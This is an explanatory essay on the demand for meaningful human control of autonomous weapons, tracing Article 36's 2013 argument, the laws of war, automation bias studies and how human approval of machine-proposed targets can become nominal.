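# Nominal human approval and the demand for meaningful human control of weapons

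## Human control of weapons before the 2013 campaign

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase for the say that a person should have when a weapon uses force. The British NGO Article 36 coined it in 2013, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The phrase is used in the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A common reassurance about such weapons is that a human will always have to approve an attack. Critics answer that the approval can be nominal, or "rubber-stamping", when someone gives it because the rules demand it but without the information, time, understanding or authority to decide otherwise. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude such approval. The worry predates the phrase, and it troubled at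 least one military lawyer who wanted these weapons as well as the people who wanted to ban them.

### Selecting and engaging a target

Selecting a target means choosing which detected object to hit, and engaging it means applying force to it. With an ordinary armed drone, a person makes the final decision to fire. The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, can select and engage targets by itself. It has been on ships since 1980 and fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* (2012).

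The crew decides in advance what the gun will fire at. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the laws of war who wrote a reply to Human Rights Watch, explained that operators can programme the gun to detect inbound missiles by parameters such as speed and altitude and then engage them automatically. Those parameters are a simple target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that a weapon treats as indicating a target. The sailor who switches on the automatic mode has therefore chosen a description, and the gun fires at whatever matches it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation mandated to promote and strengthen the laws of war, regards this as the root of the problem. The ICRC (2026) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. Most people can accept choosing a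 description rather than a specific target on the open sea, against something flying at the speed of a missile, but this is much harder to accept in a town.

Human Rights Watch classed Phalanx as automatic rather than autonomous. It relied on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between an automatic machine, which runs through a pre-programmed sequence or moves in a structured environment, and an autonomous one, which copes with open and unstructured surroundings. Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, objected that Phalanx seems to meet the US Defense Department's own definition of autonomy, and that the exemption rests on two other facts: the gun's surroundings are simple, and it shoots at munitions, not people. He noted that the British defence ministry went to the opposite extreme in 2011 and reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level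 of situational awareness. Williams's objection is the stronger argument, because a simple environment may make an automatic gun safer but does not return the decision to fire to a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers describe the person's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot engage a target until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no human input or interaction.

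Even in that last case, Christof Heyns observed, humans would remain in a "wider loop", since they would programme the goals and decide when to activate the machine. Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made this point in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) for the UN Human Rights Council.

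The vocabulary describes a person's position but not what the person can see or do there. Human Rights Watch addressed this problem by defining "fully autonomous weapon" to include weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that they were effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. Heyns took the same view five months later, explaining that a robot's decision process often runs in nanoseconds and that the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind it. He wrote that a supervisor in that position is "de facto out of the loop".

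Neither of them extended the definition to weapons with a human in the loop. A weapon that waited for a command counted as being under human command. This was a natural assumption for the drones of the time, and Heyns made it explicitly in a press statement that Lawfare reprinted. He contrasted drones, where a human decides to use lethal force, with robots whose on-board computers would decide who should be targeted. But requiring a weapon to wait for a person's command does not ensure that the person exercises any real judgment before giving it.

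### Three rules that call for judgement

What an operator is thinking matters even when the right target is hit, partly because of international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war. In *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer teaching at the Naval War College, identified distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack as the three IHL requirements that matter most for the use of such a weapon.

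Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at what is military. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions are practical duties that help attackers follow the other two rules. Under Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

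These judgments are hard to reduce to a list written in advance. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so when fighters do not wear uniforms, an attacker has to judge people by their conduct. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened civilian and a threatening fighter, whom a soldier tells apart by understanding what each intends. On proportionality, Heyns stressed that a target's value changes constantly during a conflict. A bridge may be worth a great deal on the morning an enemy column needs it and nothing the next day, while the number of people living or sheltering beside it also changes. Lawyers judge whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done with what was known at the time, a test meant for a person assessing a particular situation.

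The argument for human control does not depend on humans being good at deciding whom to shoot. Heyns conceded that a scared soldier may shoot an unknown person at once, whereas a robot could hold its fire until someone fired on it. He thought a machine might satisfy the rules in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield where it only returned fire, and fail in others, such as a street where it had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. Thurnher, who favoured autonomous weapons, accepted that humans had always made the proportionality judgement and that it was unclear whether a robot's finding would be sufficient. He thought a commander might avoid this problem by setting a limit on civilian casualties in advance.

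The ICRC takes a stricter position. A section heading in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) refers to an IHL requirement for "context-specific human assessments". If the ICRC is right, and if the operator must make that assessment when giving approval, an operator who sees only a highlighted square and a prompt cannot meet the legal requirement.

### Early warnings about empty oversight

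The earliest organised warnings came from academics. Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) at Sheffield in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for talks on prohibiting armed autonomous systems and on limiting the range and weapons of systems with a "man in the loop", so the founders did not think that having a human operator solved every problem. A year later, a majority at the committee's Berlin workshop endorsed a longer statement. Its signatories held that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any decision to use force. They also held that the quickening pace of war, which these systems would accelerate, was undermining people's capacity to make responsible decisions, a concern that applies equally to weapons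 with human operators.

Philip Alston, who held the UN post before Heyns, raised the issue of lethal robotics at the General Assembly in 2010. Human Rights Watch later quoted his warning that human rights and humanitarian bodies had hardly examined weapons with "decreased levels of human control".

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. Most of its fifty pages concern weapons that did not yet exist, and it called for a ban before anyone built them. Its discussion of missile defences already in use is more relevant to human approval. In 2005 the US Army installed C-RAM, a land version of Phalanx, at its bases in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. An Army publication stated that a human operator certified each target. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the operator would have to do this almost instantaneously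 for the gun to hit anything. It quoted the military analyst Peter Singer, who said operators had half a second to override the machine and few were willing to challenge it because they thought its judgement was better. Israel's Iron Dome sends its operator a recommended response a split second after detecting a rocket, and the operator must approve or reject it immediately.

The Army described C-RAM's operator as someone who certifies, which is in the loop, while Singer described someone who can veto, which is on the loop. With half a second to act, it is hard to see what difference this makes. Human Rights Watch connected Singer's remark about deference to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. The evidence against C-RAM's human check is only suggestive, since it comes from an Army publication and a passage in Singer's book. The targets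 were also shells, so wrongly approving a shot usually does less harm than wrongly refusing one. Human Rights Watch itself acknowledged that these stationary, defensive systems seemed less dangerous to civilians. The examples do establish that an army can truthfully report that a human certifies, even when that person has almost no room to decide.

The plainest warning about nominal human approval came from a supporter of autonomous weapons. In *No One at the Controls*, Thurnher (2012) urged the United States to commit fully to autonomous targeting, because future battles would move too fast for human controllers and enemies would jam the links to remotely operated aircraft. He nevertheless wanted commanders to set triggers that would make the machine pause for human input. If the predicted civilian harm exceeded a preset limit, for instance, a human would have to approve the attack. That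 person would need "a high degree of clarity" about the situation the robot was facing, as well as procedures and staff to support a quick decision. He warned that the oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Thurnher had no interest in a ban and raised the concern because he wanted to keep commanders within the law.

Heyns added a reason that would apply even if machines obeyed the laws of war perfectly. He argued that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and, in doing so, take responsibility for each life lost. Handing that decision to a machine "precludes a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". The qualification is reasonable, since soldiers under fire often do not deliberate either. Heyns was arguing against machines that decide alone, but his argument applies equally to an operator who approves by reflex,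 because if a human is kept in order to deliberate, one who has no chance to do so does not serve that purpose.

### From the warnings to Geneva

The American and British governments were meanwhile promising that humans would keep their part in decisions to use force, and in a directive of November 2012 the US government called for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Williams, both Human Rights Watch and Heyns feared that governments would gradually erode the oversight they had promised until it became impossible or meaningless.

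In April 2013 a coalition of NGOs coordinated by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a pre-emptive ban. Article 36, an organization named after the article of the 1977 protocol that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, was working on the same subject that spring. ICRAC and the US directive had already used the term "human control", and Article 36 added the condition that this control be meaningful.

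Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May and asked states to adopt national moratoria. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes this as the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Twenty countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, spoke for up to three minutes each, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*.

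In November 2013 the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject the following May, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members later handed the topic to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The member states work by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and any wording on human control has to be acceptable both to states that want a ban and to states that are building the weapons.

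The delegates who gathered in 2014 had several promises of human involvement to consider and some good reasons to distrust a promise alone. Critics had complained that operators lacked time and information, but had not yet worked out how much of either would be enough, or what else an operator might need for an approval to count as human control.

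## What makes a human approval nominal

A human approval is nominal when the person giving it lacks the means to decide otherwise. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) called such control "nominal" and "performative" in a statement to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

The words "to decide otherwise" matter most, because an approver who would have said yes to anything adds nothing to the machine's proposal. One can test an approval by supposing that the machine had proposed a target it should not have, such as a school bus, and asking whether this person, at this screen and under these orders, would have stopped the attack. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar idea in its general definition of control, which covers only goals "that are not a foregone conclusion".

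In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked what a person supervising any AI system needs in order to reduce its risks, and identified four conditions. The person must be able to change what the system does or what follows from it (causal power), know enough to see when to act (epistemic access), be in charge of their own actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An approver who lacks any of the first three can only approve nominally. Bad intentions don't make an approval nominal, because a reviewer who could have refused but lets a wrong target through out of malice has still made a real decision.

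### How an approval becomes nominal

Sometimes the reviewer has no information beyond the machine's signal. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses the standard example of an operator in a closed room who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on to show that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee the human a meaningful role. The light conveys only the machine's conclusion, so even a very careful operator has nothing to check it against.

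A reviewer may have plenty of information but no time to use it. How much time is enough depends on the question. The EU's data protection supervisor points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driving breaks the law. Similarly, five seconds may be enough to recognize a truck but far too little to judge whether it is a lawful target with people standing next to it. A rushed approval is equally nominal whoever caused the hurry, but the army has a better excuse if the enemy caused it. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an army that chooses a faster way of attacking cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

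A reviewer can have the video, the map and a confidence score and still not understand how the software picked this target or what it tends to get wrong. Human Rights Watch points out that the obstacle may be the model's inner workings, but also missing facts about its data, military or commercial secrecy, or poor training and documentation. Adding an explanation to the screen does not always help. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians made worse choices of antidepressant treatment when the software paired a wrong recommendation with a simple, readable explanation. Sterz and colleagues do not ask for perfect knowledge, which would be unreasonable. A reviewer can do without the mathematics of an image classifier, but needs to know, for example, that it often mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes.

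An approval is also nominal when the overseer lacks the authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. An order that forbids refusal makes refusing a pseudo-option, and fear of the consequences can do the same. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats a threatened overseer as someone who has lost self-control, because another person is steering their actions. Milder pressure can also be enough to make an approval nominal. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, and advisers could formally override it. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

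A reviewer may have the file, the time, the training and the right to refuse, yet click through out of habit after months of correct proposals. This approval still fits the definition of nominal, which depends on what the reviewer knows when approving, because a reviewer who hasn't opened the file has learned nothing from it. The organisation is often more at fault than the reviewer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) likewise criticises institutions that prize speed over verification. EDPS reports that in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed the notices without proper review while management pushed for volume.

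These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. Giving reviewers ten more minutes doesn't help if they aren't allowed to refuse. The right to refuse is of little use to a reviewer who can see only a light.

### Absence, mistakes and reasonable trust

A weapon that strikes without human approval may hit exactly the same targets as one whose operator rubber-stamps every strike, but the operator's presence leads others to believe that a human controls the weapon. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. For civilian software, the EDPS sensibly proposes that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and add safeguards accordingly.

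A bad outcome also doesn't show that an approval was nominal. Suppose an officer spends twenty minutes on a file, sees good evidence that a truck is carrying ammunition, approves the strike, and later learns that the truck was carrying cooking gas. The officer was wrong, but the approval wasn't nominal, because different evidence would have changed the answer. If another officer approves a strike by reflex and the truck does hold ammunition, that approval is still nominal. The definition concerns how the person reached the answer, so the result of one strike is weak evidence either way.

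Trust in a good instrument is harder to distinguish from nominal approval, because the two can look identical from outside. A navigator who trusts a compass, for example, does not re-derive its reading. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) even sets a design goal that users should not have to monitor an AI system in detail or intervene routinely, and it defines over-trust as trust that exceeds the system's reliability. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can use autonomous military systems as extensions of their own will and keep both control and responsibility. That seems right where someone has tested the system in conditions like the present ones and the user knows where it fails. Human Rights Watch objects that armies now field AI before such testing is complete, and that data from one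 war may be a poor guide to another. If so, much of the trust in targeting software is not yet justified.

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than the evidence justifies. Even experts are prone to it. EDPS cites a study of 27 radiologists whose accuracy in reading mammograms fell significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people tell enemies from civilians in a simulation, and found that participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young members of the public to identify aircraft within seven or ten seconds, and then usually offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. The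 cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They also changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. These results are encouraging, but they come from a survey, and participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a machine's list sees the machine's answer first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, so percentages from these studies should not be applied to weapons.

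### Two hundred proposed targets

An invented example shows what a reviewer can contribute. Software proposes 200 targets, 20 of which it has misidentified. Four reviewers handle the list in different ways.

| Reviewer | Approved | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Rejects 5% at random | 190 | 19 | 10% |
| Rejects 70% of the wrong and 5% of the right | 177 | 6 | 3.4% |
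| Rejects 10% of the right and none of the wrong | 182 | 20 | 11% |

The random reviewer rejects ten targets, on average nine right and one wrong. The wrong target is spared only because there are fewer attacks. Attacking a random half of the list would spare ten wrong targets on average, without any human review. The reviewer who catches 70% of the errors rejects 14 wrong targets and 9 right ones, so the approved list has a smaller share of wrong targets than the software's list.

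Approval filters errors only if the reviewer rejects wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. Call the share of wrong targets that the reviewer rejects *w*, and the share of right targets that the reviewer rejects *r*. Review multiplies the ratio of wrong to right targets by (1 − *w*)/(1 − *r*), so the ratio falls only if *w* is larger than *r*. Here the software's ratio was 20 to 180, and multiplying by 0.30/0.95 gives 6 to 171. A reviewer who rejected 10 wrong targets and 18 right ones would still have improved the list, because that is half of the wrong targets but only a tenth of the right ones.

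Psychologists would treat this as a problem of signal detection, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise. Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of AI in those terms, as does *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). Here the signal is the wrong target. According to Gaube and colleagues, relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. The operator with the light lacks such cues. If nothing on the screen differs between a right target and a wrong one, *w* and *r* will be equal in the long run, however conscientious the operator is.

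The fact that reviewers veto some targets therefore does not prove real control. An army whose reviewers turn down one target in twenty can tell a parliamentary committee that its people regularly overrule the machine, but it could say the same if they were like the random reviewer. Overruling can also make things worse, as in the table's last row. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and the ship shot the plane down.

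A high approval rate does not prove that control is missing, either. A perfect reviewer of this list would approve 90% of it. If the software had made only two mistakes in 200, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and the totals alone would barely distinguish this reviewer from one who approved everything. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know which targets were wrong. An army can plant known errors in the list during an exercise, but in combat investigators may learn the truth about a target late or never.

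### Filtering errors and making a judgement

Suppose a second computer program replaced the third reviewer and also rejected 70% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones. The approved list would still have 177 targets, including 6 errors, but no human would have decided anything.

The example treated "wrong" as a discoverable fact about each target. That is reasonable for a misidentified truck, but proportionality requires someone to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and the list does not contain the answer. A reviewer could catch 14 of the 20 misidentified targets without ever considering, for any of the 177 approved, whether the military advantage justified the expected harm to people nearby. That reviewer would be good at catching identification errors but would have made no legal or moral judgement.

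Even a careful approval can be nominal, because a conscientious officer may deliberate for an hour over a false account of events without catching the error. Human Rights Watch warns that an officer in this position applies the law to the software's version of events and cannot check it against what actually happened.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that human control should act as a fail-safe against malfunction, allow the law to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. The table measures only how well the reviewer does as a fail-safe. The United States, which dislikes the term "human control", draws a related distinction in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. It concedes that an operator could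 control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by "reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. It adds that automation can improve judgement by taking over basic tasks and leaving the operator more time to understand the situation. Both points are correct, and armies can fairly test themselves against the second by checking whether the time the software saved went into thinking about targets or into approving more of them.

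How much the missing judgement matters depends on what the approval is for. Someone who only wants to reduce wrongful deaths should welcome the second program if it filters better than a person, but anyone who agrees with Heyns that a human being must deliberate before a killing will object to it even if it never makes a mistake. Much of the disagreement about nominal approval is about what approval is for, and better error statistics will not resolve it.

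### Three cases

When a missile-defence operator has a few seconds to approve each interception and can do nothing in that time except trust the display, the approval is nominal. The weapon as a whole can still be under control. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that missile defences which watch an area of sky and respond to programmed radar signatures operate in "an effectively controlled manner". He wanted users to understand what will trigger the weapon and to be able to limit where and for how long it operates. Amoroso and Tamburrini would likewise accept a supervisor with a veto for purely defensive systems. People exercise this control when they set the system up, and approving each interception adds little to it. But if an airliner or a friendly jet could enter the same sky, the last-second approval has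 to catch mistaken targets, which an operator who can only trust the display cannot do.

An analyst can genuinely check one attribute of a target and still give only nominal approval to the attack. Press reports said that Israeli officers in Gaza often confirmed only that a proposed target was male, in about twenty seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably mistaken. In the example of the 200 invented targets, if all 180 right targets are men and 4 of the 20 wrong ones are women, an analyst who rejects only those 4 women approves 196 targets, of which 16, or 8.2%, are wrong. This meets the condition for filtering, since the analyst rejects a fifth of the wrong targets and none of the right ones. But the analyst has no basis for deciding whether any of the remaining men is a fighter.

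So an approval has to be judged against the question it is supposed to answer. A narrow check can be adequate if other people have properly answered the other questions. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that when commanders have chosen a target in advance, the operator need only confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful. The analyst's check is inadequate when nobody earlier has established that the man is a lawful target and everyone later assumes that the analyst did.

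Unlike the analyst, the officer who reads the whole file but may not refuse understands the evidence. This officer may conclude that the strike would be unlawful and still has to approve it. The approval is nominal because the officer has no authority to act on that judgement. This changes if the officer can send an objection to someone with the power and the time to stop the attack, but not if the objection goes into a comment box that nobody reads before the strike. Sterz and colleagues say that the causal power an overseer needs depends on the setting, and a right to pause the case and refer it upward may be enough.

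Taking away the choice may also weaken the officer's understanding of the case. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

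## Article 36's argument for meaningful control over individual attacks

Article 36 began asking for "meaningful" control because it thought the British government's promise of human control ruled out very little. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords in answer to a question about autonomous weapons that the operation of weapons systems "will always—always—be under human control", according to Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), the official record. The same record shows that moments earlier he had said a few naval defensive systems could run in automatic mode, although naval personnel would always be involved in setting the parameters. His promise therefore allowed a gun to fire by itself as long as a sailor had set it up.

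Four weeks later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* compared the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The ministry had imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then authorises an attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation. It said this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could be shown to assess the principles of IHL properly.

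The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to. The note addressed what the law would allow, while the minister described what Britain would do, and a government can decline to do something lawful. Article 36's better point was that the aircraft in the note might satisfy the minister's promise. Someone would choose the search area and the type of target and launch the aircraft, and by the standard the minister had just applied to naval guns, that person would be in control. Article 36 observed that nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human setting some parameters of its mission, yet "that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) gave the same warning about a definition that requires only a human order to deploy the system, after which the system picks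 its own targets.

If every conceivable weapon is under human control in this loose sense, a promise of human control rules out no weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *United Kingdom debating killer robots* reports that the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt went further that June and called human control "an absolute guarantee" of human oversight, authority and accountability. Human control could not guarantee any of these until someone specified how much control he meant.

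The ministry had also written in its note that distinction and proportionality would be difficult for a machine "to solve". Article 36 replied that these rules have no solution. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and the law keeps its force because people repeatedly choose to comply with it. That choice has value only if a person is free to do otherwise. Article 36 aimed this argument at machines, but it applies equally to an operator who must approve whatever appears on the screen, because that operator doesn't choose whether to comply.

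### Information, action and accountability

The April paper asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed three requirements for it, without claiming the list was complete.

The longest requirement is that the operator and the others who plan an attack know enough about the target area, the reason for proposing any specific object as a target, the objectives of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. Each item is needed to prevent a different kind of empty approval. An operator who has clear video but isn't given reasons can see a truck but can't tell why the software chose it. An operator who has the reasons but knows nothing about the surroundings may correctly confirm the truck and miss the clinic behind it. The demand for reasons applies equally to software that proposes targets and to weapons that fire by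 themselves.

Article 36 also wanted a human operator to take a positive action to initiate the attack. This excludes arrangements in which the weapon fires unless somebody objects in time, such as the half-second veto that Singer described in Iraq. It still allows an operator to approve attacks by reflex, because pressing a button is a positive action.

The last requirement is accountability for the people who assess the information and execute the attack. It rules out approval in which an officer signs a form and faces no consequences if the strike turns out to be unlawful. But accountability doesn't give anyone control, since an army can punish an operator who had no information for judging the attack. A rubber-stamping operator could meet the requirements of action and accountability by pressing the button and taking the blame, so meaningful control depends mostly on the information requirement.

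### The light and the button

In November 2013, as the members of the CCW were deciding whether to hold talks, Article 36 gave their delegates a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36 used the example of an operator who pressed a fire button "every time a light came on" to argue that having a person in, on or "touching" the loop does not ensure meaningful control. Douer and Meyer later treated this example as standard.

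Human Rights Watch and Heyns had made their complaint only about supervisors, and the example extends it to weapons that wait for a command. The example is extreme, and Article 36 did not claim that any army had built such a booth. Nor does the example offer evidence of how often real operators are in that position.

The rest of the memorandum dealt with weapons that armies already owned. The SMArt 155 is an artillery shell whose sensors search a defined area for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. It strikes the first object that matches, which might be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Nobody approves the particular vehicle, but Article 36 did not call the shell uncontrolled. It reasoned that a commander should know what else is in the area and be able to apply the law if the area is small and fixed and the time is short.

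An updated memorandum in May 2014 added the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile whose radar compares the objects it detects with a stored target signature. Its users can programme it to accept targets only inside a designated box. This limit did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, which required a human to monitor each engagement until impact. Article 36 noted that the requirement led to extra mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target.

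So the operator in the booth does not control the shots, despite approving every one. The artillery officer may control what gets hit without approving any particular vehicle, but that depends on facts that outsiders could not check. Article 36 complained that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the target profiles of such shells. It wanted states to accept that control must be "meaningful not formulaic", and having a person press a final button is the most obvious example of formulaic control.

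### Two premises and a threshold

Richard Moyes put the argument in its most compact form in a background paper for the CCW's meeting of experts in April 2016. Article 36 rested the requirement on two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
2. A person exercises no real control by pressing "fire" when a computer prompts it, if the press comes "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

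Moyes concluded that some human control is necessary and must be substantial. He described the required level as "meaningful", although he allowed that other adjectives might work.

The premise about uncontrolled force is a claim about opinion, and the evidence for it was mostly that nobody had disagreed. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) told delegates that none of them had argued for weapons without human control, or with control "devoid of meaning". But a diplomat has little to gain from defending either. The premise is also hard to dispute because it rules out so little, on its own no more than Lord Astor's promise. Even a landmine, which the ICRC counts as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, involves a person, who lays it.

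A more serious challenge comes from people who value human control only for its results. Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, argued in 2019 that human control can help armies follow the law but should not be "an end in itself". Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, quotes him with approval in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). Jensen wants the "best application possible" of the law, whether a person or a machine applies it. On that view, uncontrolled force is unacceptable only while machines apply the law badly, however many delegations disagree. The premise that uncontrolled force is unacceptable therefore needs a reason. Heyns had offered a moral one, and Moyes offered a legal one that depends on the legal meaning of "attack".

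The premise about the button is less obvious once one asks what the person must be clear about. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, tested it in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) with the case of an F-16 pilot, which Jensen retells. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed and approved a target. Planners brief the pilot and load the details into the aircraft. Bad weather hides the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot releases it without having gathered intelligence about the target or made a legal analysis. Although this is an ordinary mission, it looks uncomfortably similar to the case of the light and the button.

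The case doesn't refute the premise, which is only that pressing the button isn't enough. In Ekelhof's story, other people examined the target before the pilot took off. Article 36 allowed for this, since Moyes wrote that the information might come from a wider system of people and machines, but that at some point understanding must come together so that someone can make an informed judgement. If the targeting cell did its work, the attack was under control and the pilot's button press added little, but the pilot's competence could not make up for a cell that was only clicking through a list. The case does show that the premise can't be applied to whoever is nearest the trigger. Ekelhof preferred to start from the way armies distribute control among many people, and Moyes's wording gives little help in deciding which of them needs the clarity.

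The step to "meaningful" also has a gap. The premises are that having no control is unacceptable and that button-pressing is not real control. They rule out button-pressing only if it shares whatever makes the absence of control objectionable. It does if the objection is that nobody judged whether the attack was lawful, because the person in the booth didn't judge that either. But someone might object to uncontrolled weapons only because they leave no one to punish, and the button-presser can be punished. Others worry that governments will go to war more readily once their own soldiers are out of danger. The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the same blog, suggests that arguments of this kind may support a minimum of human involvement as a requirement separate from control. Moyes's conclusion follows for people who want a human involved for the sake of human judgement.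 Most of the campaigners did, but he should have stated that assumption.

Even then, the premises establish only that human control must involve more than reflexively pressing a button, not how much more. Moyes acknowledged this, describing "meaningful" as mainly a sign that the necessary form of control needed further definition.

### The four elements of 2016

His paper offered four "key elements" that states could use to build that definition: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard.

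The requirement concerning technology was not on the 2013 list. It rules out approval by someone who, however diligent, cannot know what the weapon will do. Moyes argued that predictability depends partly on the machine but more on how it interacts with a particular environment, so a weapon that behaves predictably on a test range may not do so in a market town. If two environments are equally complex, a larger area or a longer period of operation means less control. But a large patch of sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land.

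The other addition is time. Information that is accurate in the morning may be a poor basis for a strike at noon, because people and vehicles enter and leave the area. The commander's intentions may also change after launch. A weapon that operates for longer may therefore need some way for a person to stop it. Accountability now extended beyond the commander to the organisations that build and maintain the technology and supply the information.

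Moyes developed the elements with Heather Roff of Arizona State University for a longer paper at the same meeting, under a grant from the Future of Life Institute. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) placed the elements in three layers: before, during and after the use of force. Engineers and trainers create the conditions for control, commanders exercise it over attacks, and courts and disciplinary systems respond when it fails. The layers matter because an operator can't make up for a design that hides how the system reached its proposal. Roff and Moyes asked for interfaces designed for the practical user, "not for an ideal user in a lab", and for systems that a user can question about their goals and reasoning.

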